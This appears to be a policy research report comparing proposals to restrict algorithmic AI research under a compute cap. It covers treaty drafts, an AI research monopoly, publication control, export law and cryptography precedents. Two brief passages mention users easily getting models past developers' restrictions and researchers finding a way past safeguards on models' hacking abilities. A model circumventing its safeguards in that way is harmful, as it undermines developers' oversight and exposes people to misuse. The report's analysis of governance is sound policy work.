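The treaty also restricts more research than the later draft from November. It covers any work on AI beyond machine learning, whereas the November draft covers such work only if it would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The treaty's article on research also has no exemption for particular applications. The November draft bans fewer topics but controls more tightly which methods developers may use in larger training runs. The narrower ban gives researchers more freedom, unless the division prohibits their work anyway.

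The November text is somewhat unclear about how the research rules would ordinarily be changed. Under Article VIII, changes follow the procedure in Article III, but Article III doesn't include Article VIII in its list of provisions that the Director-General may propose to change. This is probably an oversight, since the earlier treaty included it. Negotiators would have to correct it, because nearly everything in Article VIII depends on where the division later draws the boundary of restricted research.

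Majority voting would make it easier to tighten the rules, but the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them on their own industries. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, and expect changes to be quicker if fewer governments have to approve them. Other countries would lose influence, however. Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats under the treaty but no guaranteed seat under the later draft, so their scientists could have to obey research rules on which their governments had no vote.

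### Banning, watching and instructing

A ban on named topics is only one of the measures that governments could use. Barnett and colleagues list four for research:

- Governments could define particular lines of algorithmic research and prohibit them.
- They could keep track of important researchers, including where they are and whom they work for, to make sure that none has joined a secret project.
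- They could monitor what AI researchers do, including what they do on their computers.
- AI companies could write a rule against speeding up AI research into their "model specifications", the documents that describe how their models should behave.

Only the ban directly limits what people may study. Tracking and monitoring would help governments enforce a ban, or give them warning of dangerous work they had not banned. Monitoring researchers' computers would be more intrusive than MIRI's draft proposal, which aims to be non-invasive and relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers.

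Barnett and colleagues rate tracking people and instructing models as "high" in technological readiness, and the other two measures as "medium". A high rating means that no technical obstacle prevents governments or companies from introducing the measure, not that it would work. A company can quickly add an instruction to a model's specification, but Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that users could still fairly easily get leading models to produce what their developers had tried to prevent. People could also do the research without a model's help, or use an openly available model whose behaviour they had altered. Instructing models costs little and does not intrude on anyone's privacy, so it makes sense alongside other measures, but not in place of them.

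Governments could also protect algorithms as secrets. Barnett and colleagues treat this as a way to limit the spread of dangerous technology and rate it "medium". They also summarise *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which states would keep chips, model weights and algorithmic secrets from rogue actors, and deter each other's most destabilising AI projects by threatening sabotage. Like a rule against publishing, secrecy would leave companies free to develop and use better methods.

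### A monopoly on advanced research

An alternative to banning research is to let only one international institution do advanced AI research beyond a set level of capability, as *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most things people can. The institution's members would forbid everyone outside it to train models above a compute limit. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI later chose too. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would block larger training runs.

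The monopoly is thus defined by capability, but members would enforce it by counting operations. Someone outside the institution who found a more efficient algorithm through small experiments would not exceed the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that better algorithms could make a fixed limit obsolete, so they propose lowering it over time. A falling limit would cover more and more small machines, which leads to the difficulties described earlier.

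Scientists inside the institution would work in separate compartments and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking. Other clauses would bar them from working on similar projects after they left. Reviewers would examine all results before anyone shared them, even with researchers from member countries.

Hausenloy and colleagues want this review partly because safety research can also produce more efficient methods. For example, they consider matching today's capabilities with smaller opaque models, which would make the whole system easier to understand and control. But applying the same techniques to the largest models might make those much more capable. Safety researchers could also come across a more efficient training method under MIRI's draft, which proposes that governments set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

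Concentrating the work could also slow safety research, because fewer groups would be trying different ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might reduce this problem, though it would be harder to secure. A monopoly is more permissive than MIRI's ban in that some people could go on studying advanced AI. However, only whoever controlled the institution would have the resulting methods.

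### Bans on superintelligence and automated research

Other plans forbid work based on its aim or on who does it. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out policies for national governments to adopt immediately. These would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as hacking or automated AI research. Companies would have to show before running a system that it will not use forbidden abilities, and a licensing system would cover advanced AI.

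These policies build on *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's twenty-year plan. Neither the ban on deliberately developing superintelligence nor the ban on automated research would stop a person from looking for ways to train ordinary models with less compute, because that person is not an AI system and may have no interest in superintelligence. The resulting methods could still weaken a compute limit. One commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* identified algorithmic improvement as the plan's main weakness.

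A licensing regulator could partly address this problem by refusing to approve large runs that use a worrying new method. Runs below the threshold would remain outside its control, as they do in MIRI's draft.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre concentrates on hardware in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Chips would have a known location and could block connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. An authority could also license a certain amount of training or inference, after which the chips would stop until the authority permitted more. Barnett and colleagues add that Aguirre wants stricter legal liability for AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. They mention no ban on algorithmic research in their short summary of his plan.

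Chip controls could prevent some uses of new algorithms. For example, if chips could connect only with approved partners, a developer could not use a new method to combine thousands of scattered chips. But as methods improved, developers could train more capable models with the computing power each permit allowed, unless the authority reduced that amount. The controls would also have no effect on older chips without these features.

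Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues for acting soon because algorithmic progress could, within a few years, make the resources needed to build superintelligence too small to monitor. It urges the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a similar prohibition, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for it. MIRI presents its draft as one way to put that statement into practice. But a person could sign the statement without accepting a ban on efficiency research, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for the draft's Article VIII.

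| Plan | What it would restrict | Method | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | Doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and using unapproved techniques in monitored runs | Ban, or monitoring for controlled research | National governments, supervised by the United States and China |
| Treaty published with the book | Doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research | Ban, or monitoring for controlled research | National governments, supervised by a 15-member council |
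| MAGIC | Advanced research outside one institution, and the release of its results | Monopoly, compute limit and review before release | Member states, through cloud companies |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's policies | Deliberate development of superintelligence, automated AI research and advanced training | Bans and licences | National governments, with an international treaty |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The amount of computation and the size of clusters | Permissions built into chips, and legal liability | The authority that issues the permissions, and courts |
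| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rivals' destabilising projects and the spread of algorithms to rogue actors | Threats of sabotage, secrecy and export controls | Individual states |

### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. They thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. The two governments had agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement limits one use of AI and does not restrict research. ControlAI, a campaign group, reports that it has written draft bills for Britain and the United States. These drafts reflect what its members want and are little evidence of what either government would accept.

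Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path to a full agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin to track chips and AI research. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would include what the systems can do and what hardware they run on, but not algorithms. The two countries would not negotiate limits on training and research until the third stage, and the limits would take effect in the fourth.

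Individual countries could start earlier. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions begin with the publication and funding of research. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so they would probably turn to other subjects if dangerous work lost its funding and respectability. These restrictions would be easier to introduce than a complete ban, but they would have little effect on a company that funds its own research and keeps the results secret.

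The order of the stages matters because training methods would keep improving during the negotiations. If the first three stages took four years and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute ceiling would have to be about 80 times lower than the one in MIRI's draft to give the same protection, even if the research ban then worked perfectly.

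## Which research would count as advancing AI capabilities?

Researchers need to know before they start a project whether a ban covers it. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict almost any improvement in AI methods. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict only large advances, which leaves more research legal but makes it harder to tell whether a given project is allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how governments could check compliance but treats the choice of which research to restrict as outside its scope.

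### Two definitions, clause by clause

| Subject | Treaty published with the book | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Research that meets any of five conditions | Research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Better methods | Any improvement to methods used to create frontier models that raises capability or the efficiency of development, deployment or use | Better training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources needed |
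| Training outside large data centres | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute thresholds |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that meets the general test |
| Chips | Advances in making AI-relevant chips, and better AI chip designs | The same |
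| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities |

The treaty's condition on better methods covers model architectures, optimisers, training algorithms, and ways of splitting text into pieces, selecting and generating data, and dividing work among chips. Any improvement counts, however small. A model design that reduced a chatbot's electricity use by 2% would count, because the condition includes the efficiency of deployment and use.

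Even so, the condition has a gap, because the treaty's definition of these methods leaves out anything that does not change a trained model's weights, such as better prompts. A procedure that has an existing model attempt a problem a thousand times and picks the best answer could therefore fall outside it, however much the procedure raised capability. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that a ban needs to cover inference algorithms too, but the clause on better methods in their draft refers only to training.

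The November draft gives researchers much more freedom. They could make small improvements to training, find cheaper ways to run existing models, and study unconventional kinds of AI that show no sign of leading to superintelligence.

But the draft offers no way to tell a large advance from a small one. It gives no figures for "significantly" or "dramatically", and it does not define "general-purpose AI". It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody knows how to measure whether a better optimiser brings a model closer to that. The exemption for applications also has two wordings. One protects research that does not advance general cognitive abilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence), while the other protects only research that does not advance them at all. A project that made models slightly better at general reasoning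 might satisfy the first wording but not the second. Apart from any trouble in court, this vagueness would leave careful researchers unsure whether their work was allowed.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain as a sudden leap, so a gain of that size would presumably count as dramatic. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested each gained less than a factor of two, which presumably would not count. But small gains multiply, so seven independent methods that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 would together cut it more than tenfold.

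A literal reading of the November text would permit much of what the restriction is meant to stop, since steady progress is one of MIRI's main reasons for restricting research. Scher and colleagues favour a much broader ban in the notes, and if officials followed those, researchers would lose most of the freedom that the draft's wording gives them.

### Six test cases

| Research | Treaty published with the book | November draft |
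|---|---|---|
| Faster attention algorithm with identical output | Restricted | Probably permitted |
| New optimiser | Restricted if it is an improvement | Depends on the size of the gain |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Restricted | Unclear |
| Training across distant sites | Restricted | Restricted in most cases |
| Interpretability result that suggests a better architecture | Result probably permitted, new architecture restricted | Result probably permitted, new architecture restricted if the gain is large |
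| Medical imaging model | Permitted if it uses existing methods | Permitted unless its methods advance general-purpose AI |

A faster attention algorithm such as FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention, so the trained model is no more capable. It uses less chip time, which the treaty counts as greater efficiency. Under the November draft, research on such algorithms may or may not count as advancing AI capabilities, depending on whether "computational resources" means operations or hours of chip time.

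The treaty names optimisers. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a newer optimiser gave a useful but modest gain of 1.67 in small models. A researcher with an idea for another optimiser would not know on which side of the November line it fell until she had tested it. Such tests can be quick. According to Barnett, the experiments behind AdamW, a widely used optimiser, took 1.76 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that MIRI would allow to go undeclared could do that in about 19 minutes.

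Low-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits so that chips can work faster. Both drafts prevent developers from using it to reduce their count of operations. The count is either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the number actually performed, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. However, the drafts rate a cluster's capacity by multiplying its speed by the number of bits, so a chip that works twice as fast at half the precision keeps the same rating. If researchers learned to train models with 4-bit numbers at no loss of quality, on chips that run twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, an undeclared cluster at the permitted limit could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year, compared with the two years that MIRI calculates for 8 bits. Officials would have to decide whether a doubling of speed is dramatic.

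Research on training across distant sites is the clearest case, because it threatens the monitoring of large data centres. Barnett gives DiLoCo, a 2023 method for training with little communication between groups of chips, as an example of work that could challenge limits on compute. Taken literally, the treaty covers all distributed training, including the ordinary practice of splitting a run over many chips in one building. Sensibly, the test in the November draft is whether the method would work outside monitored facilities. A company that only wanted to link two declared data centres might still fall under the ban, because the same method could link hidden ones.

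Interpretability research studies how a trained model works internally. Suppose a researcher finds that half of a model's layers contribute almost nothing to its answers. Neither draft clearly restricts this finding, because it is about an existing model. But the obvious next experiment is to train a model without those layers, which would be research on a more efficient architecture. Publishing the finding might also be restricted, since both drafts forbid governments to let anyone assist prohibited research.

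Both drafts would allow a hospital to use known methods to train a tumour-detection model. The treaty has no exemption for medical research, but the hospital would not need one, because using a known method does not improve the method. But if the hospital's engineers invented a way to train the model on far fewer scans, the technique might also help general-purpose models, and the November exemption might no longer apply.

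Both drafts let medical training exceed the cap with special permission, which under the treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the council. But the November draft does not expressly exempt these runs from its rule that training above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. A hospital could therefore develop a new method lawfully but be unable to use it in a large run.

### Four ways of drawing the line

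One option is to restrict research by its purpose, as ControlAI's proposed ban on deliberately developing superintelligence does. Officials could apply such a rule before the work begins. Scher suggests that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, partly to prevent accidental violations and partly to leave violators with fewer excuses. Reviewers could then examine each project's stated purpose.

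A purpose rule misses side effects. It would permit the interpretability study and the hospital's new training method even if they later advanced general-purpose AI. Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Researchers are also poor judges of their own work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a note about differential technological development* argues that the expected benefits of safety research lie mostly in the future, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like about its net effect, and will tend to conclude that their own work does good.

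If a rule restricts research by method, such as work on optimisers, an official can stop a project without knowing why anyone wants to do it or how it will turn out. But the rule also covers failed ideas and harmless ones, such as an optimiser that helps only with weather models, and it misses methods that do not fit the existing categories. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* gives the example of AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016 that played the board game Go. Its development does not fit neatly into the modern division between pre-training, post-training and inference.

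A rule based on methods is especially hard to apply to data. In Patel and Han's small models, better data saved more compute than better recipes did, so a ban that ignored data would miss much of the progress. But people select and clean data for many reasons, and an agreement could hardly forbid them to correct errors in a text collection. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it may cover. These limits would be easier to define than a ban on "better" data, but they wouldn't cover improvements made by hand.

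Governments could instead restrict any method with a compute-equivalent gain above a set value, such as 1.5. This would quantify the November draft's "dramatically". However, officials could apply the rule only after an experiment had measured the gain. They could then forbid further development and use, but the researchers would already know that the method works.

The number also depends on the scale of the test. Sanderson and colleagues tested rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order, on two models. With a limit of 1.5, officials would restrict the method if they relied on the result from the smaller model, but not if they relied on the result from the larger one. Other methods become valuable only in large runs, which a regulator might not want anyone to carry out. Scher writes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments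 do poorly when scaled up.

A limit on measured gains would also not cover training across distant sites, which can be dangerous even if it saves no compute. It would permit any number of small gains unless officials kept a running total. To do that, they would need measurements that do not yet exist for most methods and that Barnett's catalogue does not include.

The remaining option is a list of approved methods, like the one in the November draft for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors can apply such a list in advance without judging unfamiliar techniques. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable because people who secretly develop a method on a few chips would probably want to use it on the large, monitored clusters. Software could do much of the checking without showing the code to foreign inspectors.

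Someone would still have to decide how different a technique must be to count as new. For example, a developer might combine two approved methods in an original way, or change a setting far beyond its usual range. The November draft lets the technical body approve a set of small modifications in advance, which helps with routine adjustments during a run. If governments extended the list from training runs to research topics, it would be illegal to study any topic not on the list, which is much more restrictive than what either draft proposes.

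The approved list looks like the best of these rules for large training runs, because it does not depend on forecasts or anyone's intentions. None of the rules works well alone for research. A reasonable compromise would be to choose projects for review by their method, then use measured gains to release the harmless ones. Officials would have to accept that some discoveries would come out of permitted work, and that reviewers would delay many projects that turned out to achieve nothing.

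### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

People disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as advancing capabilities. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers worked on RLHF partly as a step towards AI that does what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products.

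Defenders of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) argue that researchers cannot make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. Several more ambitious safety proposals use the same components, such as a model that learns what a human supervisor would approve of. RLHF's defenders also think other developers would have adopted it eventually, and that avoiding it would only have hidden how capable the models already were.

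Critics reply that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI and so brought more money into the field. *compendium of problems with rlhf*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the effect on capabilities as a problem. It says that reinforcement learning already makes models more capable and could make them much more capable still.

Estimates of the size of this effect are little more than guesses. One of the developers of RLHF guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. A critic thought that the release of ChatGPT was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF. The developer replied that ChatGPT's conversational design and easy access mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have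 worked about as well. Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because it is mainly about what would have happened without RLHF.

The treaty would clearly restrict improvements to RLHF, since it names reinforcement learning and includes post-training. Under the November draft, someone defending the research could argue that RLHF makes a model more useful without bringing it much closer to superintelligence. A rule based on the purpose of the research would permit the work, but a rule based on measured gains might not, because Epoch AI reports large gains from single post-training techniques.

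Neither draft exempts safety research from its article on restricted research. The omission is strange because the November draft's restrictions are supposed to last until researchers have made advanced AI safe. One possible condition that Scher and colleagues list for lifting them is a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The treaty also lets members contribute to a fund for research on alignment and interpretability. Officials could classify safety research as controlled, which would let it continue under supervision, but neither draft requires them to.

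An exemption for safety research could cover ordinary capabilities research if it required only better results on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, for example through larger size or more training data. It combines common chat models' results on many tests into a single capabilities score, which explains around 70% of the differences in performance, and calculates how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with that score and with training compute.

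These correlations don't measure how much a particular safety technique adds to capability, because the models compared differ in many ways at once. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the technique, using equal compute, and compare its scores on safety and capability tests. Regulators could require this for safety work that involves training, and approve techniques that improve safety but leave general capability almost unchanged. The test would come too late to prevent a discovery, and it would be of little use for judging theoretical work or commercial effects like those of ChatGPT.

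Some people would reject even research that helps safety more than capabilities. *a note about differential technological development* takes this position and illustrates it with a simple model. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of sequential work, which extra researchers cannot speed up. Research that advances both safety and capabilities could then do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer and leaving too little time to solve those four problems. The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if researchers need more capable models to make progress on the slow problems, as defenders of RLHF believe. But the model does show that a regulator cannot simply subtract capability gains from safety gains.

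### Ideas from mathematics, neuroscience and chip design

Useful methods can come from people who do not work on AI. Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. If a mathematician found a practical way to multiply them in half the steps, AI training would need much less computation, as would many scientific calculations. Neither draft mentions mathematics. A rule based on the purpose of research would not cover her work, but a rule based on effects could, even though she might learn of its use for AI only after publishing it. It seems more sensible to leave the mathematics free and restrict attempts to apply it to training, but everyone would then know which mathematics could make training more efficient.

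Neuroscience raises a similar difficulty. The stakes are higher because, as Scher and colleagues observe, people learn from much less data than today's AI needs. Their notes list several approaches that governments might later restrict, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics (mapping the connections between nerve cells). Researchers also use connectomics to understand disease. Under the November draft, officials would have to decide whether a particular study was likely to lead to superintelligence, probably before anyone understood the resulting map.

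The treaty avoids that judgement by restricting all research into AI beyond machine learning. But it defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among other things. Read literally, this could include a new program for planning delivery routes. Scher and colleagues use the same definition in the November draft, but admit that it may be too broad and say it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

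Both drafts explicitly restrict chip research. A more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Scher and colleagues find no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The restriction on manufacturing advances covers "AI-relevant chips or chip components". Some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so an engineer trying to make a phone's battery last longer could be doing restricted research.

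Rules based on measured effects work better for chips than for algorithms. Inspectors can estimate a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. Scher notes that only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and that designers depend on specialised software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Governments could limit chips' speed or energy efficiency and have the manufacturers check each design before producing it.

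## Would controlling publication be enough?

Controlling publication would probably not be enough to keep a compute cap effective, because each laboratory could still use its own discoveries. The time gained would depend on how much laboratories rely on one another's ideas, and the leading ones already keep many of their methods secret.

### How much secrecy could slow a laboratory

With open publication, every developer benefits from the progress of the whole field. Suppose that a laboratory cut off from other people's results would make only a share *s* of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The formula for how long a fixed cap lasts then becomes

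*T* = ln(*D*/*K*) / (*s* ln(*g*))

where, as before, *D* is the compute that a dangerous capability takes today, *K* is the cap and *g* is the field's yearly efficiency gain. With the earlier example's 100-fold gap and threefold gain, the cap lasts 4.2 years if everyone publishes. In a field of five equal laboratories that each found different methods, *s* would be one fifth and the cap would last 21 years. If all five kept finding the same methods independently, *s* would be 1 and secrecy would gain nothing.

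Laboratories are unequal, and the cap fails as soon as the best of them reaches the dangerous capability. Suppose, using invented shares, that a large company could make 60% of the field's progress by itself and a small one 10%. After five years, open publication would have improved both companies' methods 243-fold. Under secrecy, the large company's methods would have improved 27-fold and the small company's only 1.7-fold. The large company would then have a 16-fold advantage, and it would reach the dangerous capability after seven years. Secrecy can therefore slow a field while favouring its largest members.

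### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Most of the debate about publishing AI research has been about deliberate misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps those trying to prevent it.

A publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill or money to apply it. Those who gain most can apply a result but not discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps highly capable groups, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

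Publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a danger or helps them find a remedy, but the remedy has to work and be cheap to distribute. Remedies for software flaws usually meet both conditions, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone protect a city.

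Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than software flaws. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The scam exploited people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no patch can remove. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they don't count the other benefits of publishing.

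Efficiency methods don't fit this framework well. A better optimiser is not a means of attack, and it may become dangerous when a law-abiding company uses it to train a model at the compute cap. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their reasoning could extend to careless users, but they exclude broader effects of a technology's spread, such as military instability. Gradually weakening a compute cap is closer to those effects than to an attack.

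A lower compute cap would be the nearest equivalent of a patch. Officials could impose it centrally on monitored data centres, and open publication would help them judge how fast methods were improving. But they could not enforce it on hidden clusters, whose owners could read the same papers. More people would also enter the Goldilocks zone over time, since every gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to apply the next one.

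Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that someone else would soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This part of the framework applies well to efficiency research, where each paper may matter little but the gains from many papers multiply.

### Secrecy laws and export licences

American law already restricts the spread of some technical knowledge. The strictest rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data for information about making or using atomic weapons and special nuclear material. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such information as essentially "born classified". No official has to classify it, and it is secret as soon as it exists, even if an academic with no government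 funding works it out.

Congress could try to create a similar category for AI training methods. But nuclear weapons are a fairly distinct subject, while a researcher often cannot tell how efficient a training method is until she has tested it. She might break the law by describing an experiment to a colleague before either of them knew it mattered.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies only when somebody seeks a patent. The Patent Office shows applications with possible military uses to the defence agencies, and if an agency requests a secrecy order, the office has to impose it. The inventor then receives no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order. In the 1980s the penalty for disobeying was up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reported 132 new orders in the 2017 fiscal year, including 39 on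 private inventors, and 5,792 orders in effect at the end of September 2018.

Secrecy orders can come too late. As Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, three Israeli computer scientists applied in July 1986 for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret code. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order the following January, at the US Army's request, although the three had already presented the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. Colleagues and a newspaper reporter then contacted the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the government withdrew the order within two days.

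An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. A company that wants to keep a training method secret already has good reason not to apply, because a patent would disclose the method to competitors.

Under American export controls, the sender needs a licence to pass controlled technology to a foreigner, even a colleague in the same American laboratory. The Export Administration Regulations exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. These exemptions protect universities, but they work against publication control. A company that keeps a controlled method secret may need a licence to show it to a foreign engineer, but it can generally avoid that requirement by publishing the method.

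The government has tried to extend these controls to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the department announced that it would replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to a May 2026 post on chip licences by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

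The department went further in a letter of June 12, 2026, which ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

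The legal basis for the letter is uncertain. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

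The episode shows that a government can restrict one company's product within days. It is weaker evidence that a government could restrict research, because the letter controlled access to finished models and left Anthropic free to develop new training methods. An unpublished training method may fit the law's definition of technology better than a model does, since the definition covers information needed to develop or produce other controlled items. But even a valid licence requirement would only keep the method from foreigners, and an American laboratory could still use it in its own training runs.

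### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography is the closest precedent for publication control in AI. Governments did most of the research in it until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not break and expose weaknesses in American ones.

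According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), the US government first tried, and failed, to get the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over nuclear information. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned a professional association that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some students' papers to make sure the presenters' universities would defend them.

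In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would promptly return each one with any requests for changes and, where feasible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two of its members, and the President's science adviser would appoint the other three. Authors and journals could still ignore the outcome.

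By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under its voluntary review system according to Wallerstein, or 35 according to Landau. Both report that it raised concerns about only two. Landau adds that the total had passed 500 by early 1988 and that at least one researcher had withheld a result at the agency's request. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) judged that the voluntary system had failed and proposed a law authorising limited review. However, the National Research Council found the voluntary system still operating in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research. The review had no clear end, and cryptography spread while it continued. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director at the time of the academics' work, later thought he should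 have been less concerned about it.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy this arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject well because it used codes itself. By contrast, MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to AI research. A reviewer of efficiency research would also have to object much more often, because reducing the compute needed for training is the whole purpose of many AI papers, whereas only about one cryptography paper in twenty caused concern.

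A voluntary system also works least well for the most important results. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because journals and the agency received manuscripts at the same time. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, would have been such a case in AI, and its authors might not have thought it dangerous.

The government controlled products more successfully than papers. Diffie and Landau explain that American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to make two versions of everything. Export limits on strong cryptography therefore kept it out of many products sold in the United States too. In 1992 the government agreed to streamline approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. The government substantially relaxed the export limits in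 January 2000.

MIRI's list of approved techniques for large training runs is the AI equivalent of controlling products. It seems more promising than reviewing papers, though publication control could still help with the small runs and hidden clusters that the list would not cover.

### What companies already keep secret

AI companies already withhold a good deal of their research for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, training compute and training method. Other developers publish much more, including the methods in Barnett's catalogue. Nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable methods remain secret.

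Secret methods don't necessarily stay exclusive for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results on many tests, along with its weights and a paper describing the training method. Competitors had at least learned from o1 that such training worked, which is valuable to know even without the details.

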